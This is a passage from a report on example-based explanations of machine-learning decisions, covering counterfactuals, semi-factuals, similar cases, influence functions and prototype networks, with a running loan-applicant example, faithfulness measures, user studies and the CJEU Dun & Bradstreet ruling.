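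The many programs that generate counterfactuals weigh the requirements differently. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten of them on 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network, then used every program to explain 200 of each model's decisions.

In one example, a model predicts that a 26-year-old woman earns less than 50,000 dollars a year. To find a counterfactual, two programs changed only her capital gains, from zero to 8,614 dollars. Another raised her capital gains to 28,533 dollars and her age to 50. A fourth changed her record to that of a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married but whose family role was "wife". One program found no counterfactual.

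*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) gives a similar example of a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the figure for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features. The paper adds that some programs can give different answers when run again with the same model, data and settings.

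Brughmans and colleagues measured the disagreement by counting the features that at least one program left out of its explanation of a decision. For the random forests, this averaged 99.6% of features across all ten programs. Among the four programs that optimize only for closeness or sparsity, it was 97%, so programs with similar objectives disagreed too. Anyone who can choose among the programs can therefore keep almost any feature out of the explanation.

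A high figure doesn't mean that the programs are wrong about the model. As Brughmans and colleagues note, making the changes in a counterfactual always flips the decision, so each explanation is correct in that sense. A program that changes one feature out of 14 leaves out 93% of them by itself. The lender's model would reach 100% with two counterfactuals, one changing only the debt and the other only the income, even though both would be correct and the rule behind them fits on one line.

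The disagreement does undermine explanations that give a single "because". "The model refused you because of your debt" suggests that income was not the problem, but the score of −1 came from both. Blaming only income would mislead in the same way. The lender would be more accurate if it said that either change would have been enough and explained how its program chose which changes to show. Brughmans and colleagues also call for openness about how an explanation was produced. Developers currently often have no principled reason for choosing one explanation over another. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers relied on rules of thumb such as personal preference. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that other kinds of explanation also lack a single agreed standard of quality.

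### "Even if" explanations

*Even If Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), a survey of semi-factual methods, traces their use in AI to a 2004 program by Doyle and colleagues. To defend sending home a patient with a moderate temperature, the program would show a past patient who had a much higher temperature and was also sent home. If the decision was right in the more extreme case, it should be right in this one. The programmers had to specify by hand which differences users would find convincing, and had to revise these settings halfway through one of their user tests.

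KLEOR, a method that Cummins and Bridge published in 2006, avoids the manual work by using the nearest unlike neighbour as a guide. Its simplest version takes the cases with the same decision as the query and picks the one closest to that neighbour. On the lender's raw figures, this is again the unhelpful E. E is closer to A than B or C is, but the applicant lies between E and the boundary. A stricter version only accepts cases that are closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is, and none of the lender's refused borrowers qualifies. Since 2020, several programs have avoided this shortage by inventing cases. One of them, PIECE, alters an image step by step towards the other class and stops just before the decision changes.

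Aryal and Keane used seven datasets to compare five methods that use real cases. One was their own simple baseline, which looks for a case that matches the query on most features but differs as much as possible on one. It found the most distant semi-factuals overall, but on three datasets every case it chose differed from the query in more than three features. It would also choose E for the applicant, so a method that scores well on distance can still produce explanations that don't help the person.

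Semi-factuals also affect people differently from counterfactuals. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by McCloy and Byrne (2002) in which people read about Philip, who has an allergic reaction after choosing an ice-cream sundae. People judged his choice to be more of a cause when they read that he would have had no reaction "if only" he had chosen something else, and less of a cause when they read that he would have reacted "even if" he had chosen the banana split. Aryal and Keane conclude that semi-factuals convince people that the outcome would have happened anyway and discourage them from questioning it.

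This can be reassuring when the decision is sound. One of their examples is an intern who learns that a tumour would need surgery even if it were half the size. But the same effect can discourage someone who has good reason to try again. An applicant who hears "even if you had earned 49,000 euros, we would have refused you" may conclude that income doesn't matter, or that the case is hopeless, when an income just above 50,000 would have been enough. The statement is true, sparse and close to the boundary, so it meets most of the technical requirements. Aryal and Keane add an ethical requirement that the stated difference should not mislead.

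Giving a counterfactual along with the semi-factual removes most of the danger, because the applicant would then know that the model refuses at 49,000 and approves at 51,000. Poché and colleagues caution that even the pair can mislead if the decision boundary is folded, because a straight line between the two cases may cross it several times. A more complicated model than the lender's could refuse at 49,000, approve at 49,500 and refuse again at 50,000.

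Users liked semi-factuals in early tests, and in one test they were more satisfied and more confident with them than with ordinary similar cases. But satisfaction doesn't show that they understood the model better. Aryal and Keane call the shortage of user studies a severe limitation.

### What users gain from counterfactuals

Researchers have tested counterfactuals on people more often than semi-factuals, but still rarely. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method included any user evaluation. In the earlier studies they review, people generally reported that counterfactuals helped them, but tests of their understanding and studies of trust gave mixed results.

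Their own experiment tested whether a range of values works better than a single case. An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that the model approves anyone with an income between 40,000 and 42,000 euros and a debt between 15,000 and 19,000. Even the worst combination in those ranges, an income of 40,000 and a debt of 19,000, scores +0.2.

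In one study, 236 people recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site, Mechanical Turk, estimated Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. Each person saw ten features of a house, such as its living area and year of construction. One group got no explanations, one got feature importance scores, one got single counterfactuals and one got intervals. The counterfactuals showed what would have to change for the model to predict a price 50,000 euros lower.

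The experiment had three parts. In the first, participants saw the model's prediction with its explanation and estimated the true price of 20 houses. The interval group's estimates were significantly more accurate than those of the group without explanations. Single counterfactuals came close to a significant improvement (p = 0.079), but importance scores did not (p = 0.163). In the second part, participants estimated both the true price and the model's prediction for another 20 houses before seeing either. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

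In the third part, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. Greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card. When participants could see all ten features, the interval group used the model's estimate significantly more often than the group without explanations. When the program hid three features, all groups used the model's estimate at similar rates, in more than half of cases.

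In Röber and colleagues' experiment, only intervals did significantly better than no explanation, but there was no significant difference between intervals and single counterfactuals. These results don't support their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. The groups averaged 59 people, which may have been too few to detect a difference.

The evidence that intervals improved understanding is also weak. In the first part, participants could see the model's prediction, so they could have improved just by staying closer to it. None of the explanations helped in the second part, which tested more directly whether participants had learned how the model behaves. Röber and colleagues describe the transfer of understanding as limited.

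Relying more on the model probably helped participants in this experiment, because they tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether seeing intervals would also make people rely too much on a bad model. Unlike these participants, a loan applicant has no estimate to submit and mainly wants to know what to change or contest.

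### A right to an explanation in EU law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but proposed that organisations should give people counterfactuals anyway. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people do have a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The judgment interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

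The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

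The Court says that "it could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual does this, and so does a pair of cases on either side of the boundary. But the wording doesn't require this kind of explanation, and a counterfactual alone may not satisfy the rest of the ruling. An applicant who is told "With a debt below 20,000 euros, we would have approved you" learns that the lender used the debt, but not that it also used income, or whether it used age.

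## Whether the examples reflect the model's reasons

The lender could explain the refusal by pointing to borrowers B and C, to an invented applicant with a smaller debt whom the model would approve, or to a past loan that changed the rule during training. All of these examples could be accurate, but they relate to the refusal in different ways. An applicant who doesn't know how an example relates to the refusal can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

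### Four relations between an example and an output

Some examples are part of the model's computation. A k-nearest-neighbour model computes its answer from the stored cases closest to the query, so deleting one of those cases may change its answer to the same query.

An influential training example is *part of the model's history*. Deleting it can change the output only if the lender retrains.

A counterfactual is evidence of what the output depends on. The model gives it a different output from the query, so at least one of the features that differ between them must affect the output. This holds even if the counterfactual is invented, so that it describes no real person and played no part in training or in computing the query's output.

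A similar case may only resemble the query, without reflecting the model's reasons. If a program found it by comparing raw features, the lender could replace the model with a completely different one without changing how similar the two files are.

| Relation | Typical example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the computation | A neighbour in a k-nearest-neighbour model | Delete it and run the model again |
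| Part of the model's history | An influential training example | Delete it, retrain, and run the new model |
| Evidence of what the output depends on | A counterfactual | Run the model on it |
| Resemblance | A similar case found on raw features | Compare the two cases |

One case can have several of these relations. Borrower A is the applicant's closest match on the raw figures and the nearest unlike neighbour, and A's loan may also have influenced the training. A's file looks the same whichever relation it is meant to illustrate, so the user needs a label that says which one.

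It is harder to judge whether examples reflect the model's reasons when the search uses the model's contributions or latent representations. Comparing two models shows that these examples can reveal little about a model, even though it helps to select them.

### Two models with the same similar cases

Suppose the lender has a second model, which approves an application if

income − 1.5 × debt − 0.2 × age

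is above zero, with money in units of 10,000 euros and age in decades. This model counts debt less heavily than the first but penalises age. Every ten years of age cost an applicant as much as a 2,000-euro cut in income. The table compares the two models, using the distance between contributions to find similar cases.

| Applicant | Score, first model | Score, second model | Decision of both | Distance, first model | Distance, second model |
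|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | −1 | −0.35 | refuse | | |
| A | +1 | +1.15 | approve | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| B | −1 | −1.20 | refuse | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| C | −1 | −0.70 | refuse | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| D | +1 | +1.65 | approve | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| E | −3 | −2.35 | refuse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| F | +4 | +3.50 | approve | 3.61 | 3.04 |

The two models make the same decision for each of the seven people, and B and C are the closest cases for both. But the models can differ on other applicants. If someone earns 40,000 euros and owes 21,000, the first model refuses the loan at any age, while the second approves it at age 30 (score +0.25) and refuses it at age 60 (score −0.35).

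An applicant who sees B and C can't tell which model made the decision. The applicant might even conclude that age doesn't matter, because the program has matched a 30-year-old with two 60-year-olds. That would be correct for the first model and wrong for the second.

A real counterfactual doesn't distinguish the two models either. The nearest unlike neighbour on raw features is A for both, because the search uses only their decisions on the recorded cases, which are identical. An invented counterfactual does show a difference: with everything else unchanged, the first model would approve the applicant at any debt below 20,000 euros and the second at any debt below about 22,700. The income limits also differ, at 50,000 euros for the first model and 43,500 for the second.

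An auditor couldn't tell even from these figures that the second model uses age. To find out, the auditor would have to think of changing the age, and to do so for the right person. This applicant is so far below the limit that changing the age alone would reverse the refusal only for someone younger than 12 and a half, and a program that looks for realistic counterfactuals would never suggest that. The age penalty does show up for the person who owes 21,000 euros, whom the second model approves at 42 and refuses at 43.

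Some proposed measures of faithfulness would miss the problem. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a framework for evaluating prototype explanations, measures fidelity by whether the model gives the same output for the query and the prototype shown. B and C would pass this test under both models, since both models refuse them. The framework also requires two models that agree on every possible input to have the same explanations. The lender's models agree on only seven people, so their explanations may differ, and here they should. The requirement is debatable, because two models could agree on every input while computing their answers differently, and an explanation of the computation would then have to differ.

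### Three tests of similarity measures

Researchers can run a cruder version of this comparison on real networks. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested 14 ways of scoring how relevant a training example is to a query. They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with both simple linear classifiers and deep networks.

The model randomization test, adapted from work on heat maps, compares a trained network with one whose weights are random. The relevance measure being tested ranks all the training examples for the same query, once using each network. The two networks compute their answers in completely different ways, so a measure that depends on the model should produce unrelated rankings. If the rankings are nearly the same, the measure barely depends on the model.

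The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked example belongs to the class that the model predicted for the query. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a model to tell only those two apart. They then checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the query. If "cat" and "frog" were merged into the same large class, the top-ranked example for a cat should be another cat rather than a frog.

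The table gives the results for five of the measures. The last two columns show the average share of queries that passed.

| Measure | Model randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
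| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Raw-input distances must fail the randomization test because they ignore the model. More surprisingly, measures that combine all the hidden layers also fail. On some datasets, the correlation between the trained and random networks' rankings was above 0.7. A random network's early layers presumably still preserve much of the input, so images that start out alike remain alike. A search on latent representations therefore doesn't necessarily reflect what the network has learned.

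Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which did best on both class tests. But they intend those tests to measure plausibility, and only the randomization test to measure faithfulness. They reason that people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and that an explanation like "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks like a mistake even when the prediction is right.

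A low score on the class tests therefore doesn't show that a measure is unfaithful. An example from another class can have a large influence, like the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a clownfish. The results in the table also suggest that the class tests can reward measures that ignore the model. On the subclass test, distance on raw inputs did slightly better than distance in the last hidden layer, and a measure that failed the randomization test got the second-best score in the table.

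Influence functions have a weakness as a source of examples for users, because their scores grow with the size of a training example's gradient and a few examples have extremely large gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions selected these few examples for many different queries, whatever the class. A version that divides out the gradient's size scored 0.779 and 0.659. An example that affects almost every output may well be influential, but it does little to explain why this query got its output.

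The near-perfect class score of the gradient cosine has a less impressive explanation. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the measure is a product of two similarities:

cos(gradients) = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the raw inputs of the query and the training example, and r and r′ are lists of the errors in their class probabilities, with the query's predicted class treated as correct. The value of cos(r, r′) cannot be negative when both cases have the same class, but it often is when the classes differ. This pushes examples from other classes down the ranking, so the measure comes close to having the class filter built in.

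With only two classes, the gradient cosine hardly depends on the model. If the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.7, the errors are −0.3 for that class and +0.3 for the other. The two errors are always equal and opposite, so cos(r, r′) is exactly +1 for cases of the same class and −1 for cases of different classes. The gradient cosine is therefore just the cosine similarity of the raw inputs, with a plus or minus sign. If the lender ran either of its two models as a classifier of this kind, the gradient cosine would rank C first at 0.97, E second at 0.95 and B third at 0.89. The ranking would be the same for both models and would count age fully, although the first model ignores age. So the measure that did best in these tests can reveal very little about a simple model, though the problem is less extreme in deep networks, whose gradients also cover the inner layers.

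### Consistency and sufficiency

Another approach is to ask whether the explanation determines the decision. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that apply to any kind of explanation. Let f(x) be the model's decision on case x and e(x) the explanation that the user sees. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision:

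consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

Sufficiency is the same probability for all the cases that the explanation fits, including those that came with a different explanation:

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

In one illustration, a model labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is that the picture contains a zebra. Consistency requires that every picture given this explanation also be labeled "savannah". Sufficiency requires the same label for every picture that contains a zebra, even one whose own explanation is that it contains a baobab tree.

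Suppose a program shows ten loan applicants the same example, borrower A, because A is nearest to each of them on the raw figures. The model approves eight of the applicants and refuses two, so the program has used the same file to justify opposite decisions. The consistency is 0.8 for each approved applicant and 0.2 for each refused one, which averages 0.68 over the ten.

A program can be consistent without explaining anything, though. As in Kenny and Keane's agreement test, it gets a perfect score if it searches only among cases with the same decision the model has just made. It would still get a perfect score if it showed E to everyone the model refused and F to everyone the model approved.

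Sufficiency is more demanding, but testing it requires deciding which other queries a past case applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest either the queries for which it is the nearest stored case or those within a fixed distance of it. A user can't check the first option without seeing all the stored cases. For a counterfactual, the natural choice is every case closer to the query than the counterfactual is. If the counterfactual really is the closest case with a different decision, all of those cases must get the same decision as the query.

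For the lender's first model, leaving age aside, the nearest point on the boundary is 0.45 from the applicant. The model refuses everyone closer than that, so the sufficiency within that distance is 1. The nearest real counterfactual, A, is at a distance of 1.00. About 23% of the circle of that radius around the applicant lies on the approved side, so the sufficiency there would be about 0.77 if applicants were spread evenly. A is a true counterfactual, but it makes the refusals seem to extend farther than they do.

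These measures can be tested only if explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every query gets a different explanation, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful system from one that scores 0.5. In one experiment, they explained a film-review classifier by highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the most weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency, while always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. Highlighting the entire review is perfectly consistent in principle, but its estimated score was zero because no two reviews were alike. Invented counterfactuals have the same problem, since hardly any two applicants get the same one. A tester has to group them first, for example by which features go up and which go down. A small set of prototypes is much easier to test because the same ones recur.

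The scores also depend on who the applicants are, so a bank that tested its explanations on young borrowers would have to test them again before using them for pensioners. Similarly, an explanation method for an animal recogniser could safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

### Looking for an unknown shortcut

An auditor of the lender's second model has to think to check age to find the penalty. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a problem nobody suspects. A spurious cue is a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

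They created such cues themselves. One of their networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and they added a hospital tag to all the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used normal networks in which this happened less than 10% of the time.

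One explanation they tested ranked training images using influence functions. When the query contained the cue, the network that relied on the cue had more top-ranked images containing it than the normal network did. An engineer who already suspected that the network relied on the cue could confirm it this way. When the query didn't contain the cue, a statistical test found no difference between the two networks. The test compared only the share of top-ranked images that came from the query's class, so it could have missed other differences between the rankings, though an engineer looking at two or three images would probably miss them too.

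Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants | Explanation | Normal model | Model relying on a cue |
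|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | None | 4 | 4 |
| Not warned | Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Warned | None | 3 | 4 |
| Warned | Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw influential images without a warning were more cautious than those who saw no explanation, but they were equally cautious about the faulty model and the normal one. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2 on a five-point scale, had been warned and used a method that measures how much the model depends on a concept chosen in advance, so somebody had to think of the cue first. Medians are a coarse measure, but there is no sign in these that influential images helped people tell the two models apart.

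This doesn't contradict Koh and Liang's success with the four children in the hospital data. They had planted that problem themselves, and they examined a prediction for a child. Influential examples can confirm where a problem came from once someone has found a prediction that shows it.

### The case against similar cases

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, goes further and argues that developers shouldn't use similar cases to explain most models. He distinguishes between soundness, which means an explanation contains nothing false, and completeness, which means it leaves nothing out. "We refused you because similar borrowers defaulted" is sound only if the model compares borrowers, which few models do. He estimates from a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, that nearest-neighbour models, which do make such comparisons, made up at most 3.3% of the answers.

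Unsound explanations can contradict the predictions they are meant to explain. Dodge had earlier co-written a study of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One kind of explanation told people how many past defendants had the same features and how many of those had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the matching defendants had the outcome that the model predicted. Participants also rated this kind of explanation as the least fair.

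Dodge's other objection is that the same distance can matter a great deal for one person and not at all for another. An extra 10,000 euros of debt would turn A's approval into a refusal, but F could borrow that much more and still have a score of +2. Distance also means less when the records leave out something important. For example, two drivers with similar insurance records may differ in how much they drink.

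He concludes that a few similar cases are weak evidence for a strong claim, since one can't prove that a system is fit for use by giving examples. He prefers explanations that describe the decision boundary, including statements about which single changes would reverse the decision. Such statements are counterfactuals in this report's terms, so his argument applies to similar cases and not to examples in general.

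Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the whole practice of explaining black boxes after the fact, which she says is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do great harm. She argues that developers should instead build models people can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

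The lender could not rebut Rudin's argument, because either of its rules fits on one line and an applicant who read the second would see that age counts. B and C would be a poor substitute for the rule. Her argument is harder to apply to images, where no short rule can distinguish one species of bird from another.

A defender of similar cases can accept most of this and claim only that they are evidence supporting a prediction, which is how Hanawa and colleagues describe them. On this view, the defaults of B and C help to show whether the refusal was wise, whichever model made it, just as a doctor can learn from an earlier patient without knowing how the diagnostic software works.

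The contradictions that Dodge counts as failures then become useful. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend but most identical defendants did not, a judge has a good reason to look more closely. The model may still be right, especially if there were only three identical defendants, but hiding the conflict would not help anyone. It would be wrong, though, to say that the model made its prediction because of those cases. Hanawa and colleagues describe the typical explanation as saying that a model labels an image a cat because similar images in its training data were cats, which is false for most models. A program could avoid the error by labelling the cases "for comparison".

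The drawback of this defence is that it changes what counts as a good search. A search on raw features fails the randomization test, but that is not a fault if the program only has to find comparable cases, and it may even be an advantage. If a network relies on a hospital tag, the cases it represents as similar will often share the tag and seem to confirm its mistake. Adebayo and colleagues similarly warn that when a model is faulty, a high share of top-ranked images from the right class can give users false confidence. A search that follows the model more closely can reveal more about the model, but the cases it finds are a less independent check on the model's output.

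### Models that answer from examples

The remaining option is a model that computes its answers from examples. Suppose the lender dropped its rule and decided each application by whether the single nearest borrower on the raw figures had repaid. The nearest borrower to the applicant is A, who repaid, so the model would approve the loan. Showing A's file would then be a sound explanation, because the decision would be based entirely on A.

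It is still not a complete explanation, because the neighbours determine the output but don't show which features made them the neighbours. A is the same age as the applicant, so nothing in the file suggests that age could matter. But if the applicant were 46, with the same income and debt, B and C would be closer than A and the model would refuse. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about data with hundreds or thousands of features.

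Barceló and colleagues therefore explain nearest-neighbour models with counterfactuals and with small sets of features that guarantee the decision. For a handwritten 4, they found that changing 13 of the 784 pixels would make the model read it as a 9. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but their programs took less than two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases.

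Comparing raw pixels works badly for photographs, so researchers have built networks that compare latent representations instead. The best known is ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) likens it to an ornithologist pointing out the typical parts of a bird, and reports that it was about as accurate as a similar network without prototypes.

ProtoPNet first turns the picture into a grid, with a list of numbers for each position. It compares each list with its stored prototypes, which are also lists of numbers. If d is the distance between the two, the similarity is

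similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when d is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the picture. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class. Near the end of training, each prototype is moved onto the closest patch from a training image of its class, so the network can show the user a real piece of a picture.

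The prototypes are therefore part of the computation, but showing only the strongest ones can still mislead. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with two species of penguin and five prototypes. The example names the prototypes only for readers, since the network doesn't name them.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first picture | Similarity, second picture |
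|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first picture scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. The second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin. In both pictures the strongest match is the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8. A program that shows only the top prototype would therefore give the same explanation for two different classifications, which violates consistency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it.

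Soria and colleagues propose showing enough similarities to guarantee the network's answer. For the first picture, three are enough: the 8 for the royal's beak, the 1 for the emperor's beak and the 3 for the neck patch. Whatever values from 0 to 8 the other two similarities took, "royal" would still win by at least 24 points. This explanation includes what the network did not find, which a display of the best matches always leaves out. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to newer prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways.

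Such a guarantee concerns similarity as the network measures it, which may not match what people see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained three ProtoPNets to recognise 200 bird species. They found that the networks could rate image parts as similar when they look different to people, and the reverse. After they changed some pixels too slightly for people to notice, a network matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, while still naming the species correctly.

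Their other experiment tested a problem that could arise without deliberate tampering, for example if the training pictures came from different sources. They compressed the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The networks then found strong matches in compressed test pictures, but the similarities fell sharply for uncompressed versions of the same pictures, which look almost identical to people. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, but the user would see only two patches of bird side by side, so a spurious cue can stay hidden even when the examples are part of the computation.

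Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a warning and say the explanations usually make sense. They think the problem is more serious in medicine, because anyone can see that a head doesn't match a stomach, but few people could spot the same kind of error in a scan. Training on altered pictures made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Later work has found the same gap in newer designs. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) produced a network that identifies birds with 85% accuracy while using pieces of car pictures as its prototypes. The network does use these similarities to classify the bird, but "this bird looks like that car" doesn't explain the classification to a person. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also questions the highlighted patches. ProtoPNet finds them by enlarging its grid of similarities to the size of the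 picture, which assumes that each position in the grid still corresponds to the same place in the picture. If the network has mixed information from different places, the highlighted patch may not be the part that produced the match.

Some newer networks are designed to close the gap by selecting prototypes that look more like the query. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports an average improvement of 17% over the best earlier network on five datasets. It also does better on a subclass test much like Hanawa and colleagues'. Both results concern plausibility, and the 17% figure comes from software that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. The paper describes human judgements as the ideal test but says that collecting them was not feasible.

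## Whether similar cases help people catch a model's errors

A user can check a model's output by comparing the input with similar cases. Suppose a program labels a photograph of a bee-eater as a lorikeet and shows three photographs of lorikeets from its training data. The user may notice that the lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird being labeled lacks, and reject the label. The lorikeet photographs would be just as useful if a person had chosen them instead of the program.

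The comparison can also fail. If two species look almost the same, the user sees no mismatch, and the resemblance may make a wrong label more convincing. The user may also notice a difference that doesn't matter and reject a correct label.

Experiments on this question have measured different things. Many ask participants to judge whether each output is correct. A few ask them to predict what the model will do, which tests what they have learned about it. Others use questionnaires about trust, satisfaction or how well people feel they understand the model. A participant might be good at spotting wrong outputs without being able to predict the model's next output, and another might feel satisfied while doing badly at both tasks.

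Scores for judging outputs also depend on how many of the outputs are wrong. A participant who accepts everything scores 90% if one output in ten is wrong, but 50% if half are. Researchers usually show a much higher share of errors than the model would make in normal use, because otherwise participants would see too few. As a result, an explanation that makes people more trusting or more suspicious can look better or worse than it would in practice.

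### Everyday photographs and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether similar images help people judge an image classifier's labels. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and said whether the label was correct. One group saw only this information, while another also saw three neighbours, the training images from the predicted class whose latent representations were closest to the photograph's.

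Three other groups each saw a different kind of heat map instead. Two of the heat maps, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, mark the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the label. The third marks the main object in the picture without using the classifier.

One experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from animals to household objects. The other used photographs of 120 dog breeds. After the researchers excluded people who failed the check questions, 161 participants remained in the first experiment and 159 in the second. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

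| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and main-object heat map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours did best, and their lead over the GradCAM and main-object groups was statistically significant. On dog breeds, people who saw neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score. In a small ImageNet follow-up with machine-learning researchers, the six who saw neighbours also did better, averaging 76.67% compared with 68.00% for the five who saw GradCAM.

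The reversal probably happens because the program searches only the predicted class. When the classifier mislabels an everyday object, even the closest pictures from the wrong class often look different from the query, as the lorikeets did. But when it mislabels a dog, it usually picks a breed that resembles the right one. Nguyen and colleagues mention mountain dogs and Gordon setters, which most people can't tell apart. If the classifier confuses them, the program shows the dogs of the wrong breed that look most like the one in the photograph, so the wrong label seems correct.

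Before each question, all participants saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it, including the group that otherwise saw only confidence scores. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding the closest examples to random ones, and for dogs, adding them made people's judgements worse.

The dog result also depends on an unusual mix of photographs. Only a third had correct labels. Another third had ordinary labelling errors, and the rest were adversarial examples, altered to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group that judged the dog photographs. On the adversarial dogs, people who saw neighbours or heat maps were more likely to accept the wrong label than people who saw only the confidence score.

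Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be with unaltered photographs if right and wrong labels were as common as in the original datasets. For dogs, the group shown neighbours had the highest estimated accuracy, at 82.88%. A program that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.14%, higher than all the other groups. For ImageNet, neighbours added about four percentage points to the 84.79% that people scored with the confidence score alone, and heat maps added two to four.

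The two dog results are compatible. The classifier labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, so the second estimate mainly reflects how often people accept correct labels. Neighbours from the predicted class seem to help people do that, but they are much less helpful for noticing when the classifier has confused two similar breeds.

### Showing the rival classes

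One remedy is to show neighbours from other classes as well. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with photographs of 200 bird species in *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours). Their program shows the nearest training image from each of the five species that the model ranks as most probable. A user given the label "Caspian tern" sees a Caspian tern next to four similar birds, and can check whether one of the others is a better match.

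The rival examples contain evidence about the right answer. The researchers trained a second network to compare a query image with the nearest image from each of the ten most probable species. When they used its scores to adjust those of the original classifier, accuracy rose from 85.83% to 88.59%.

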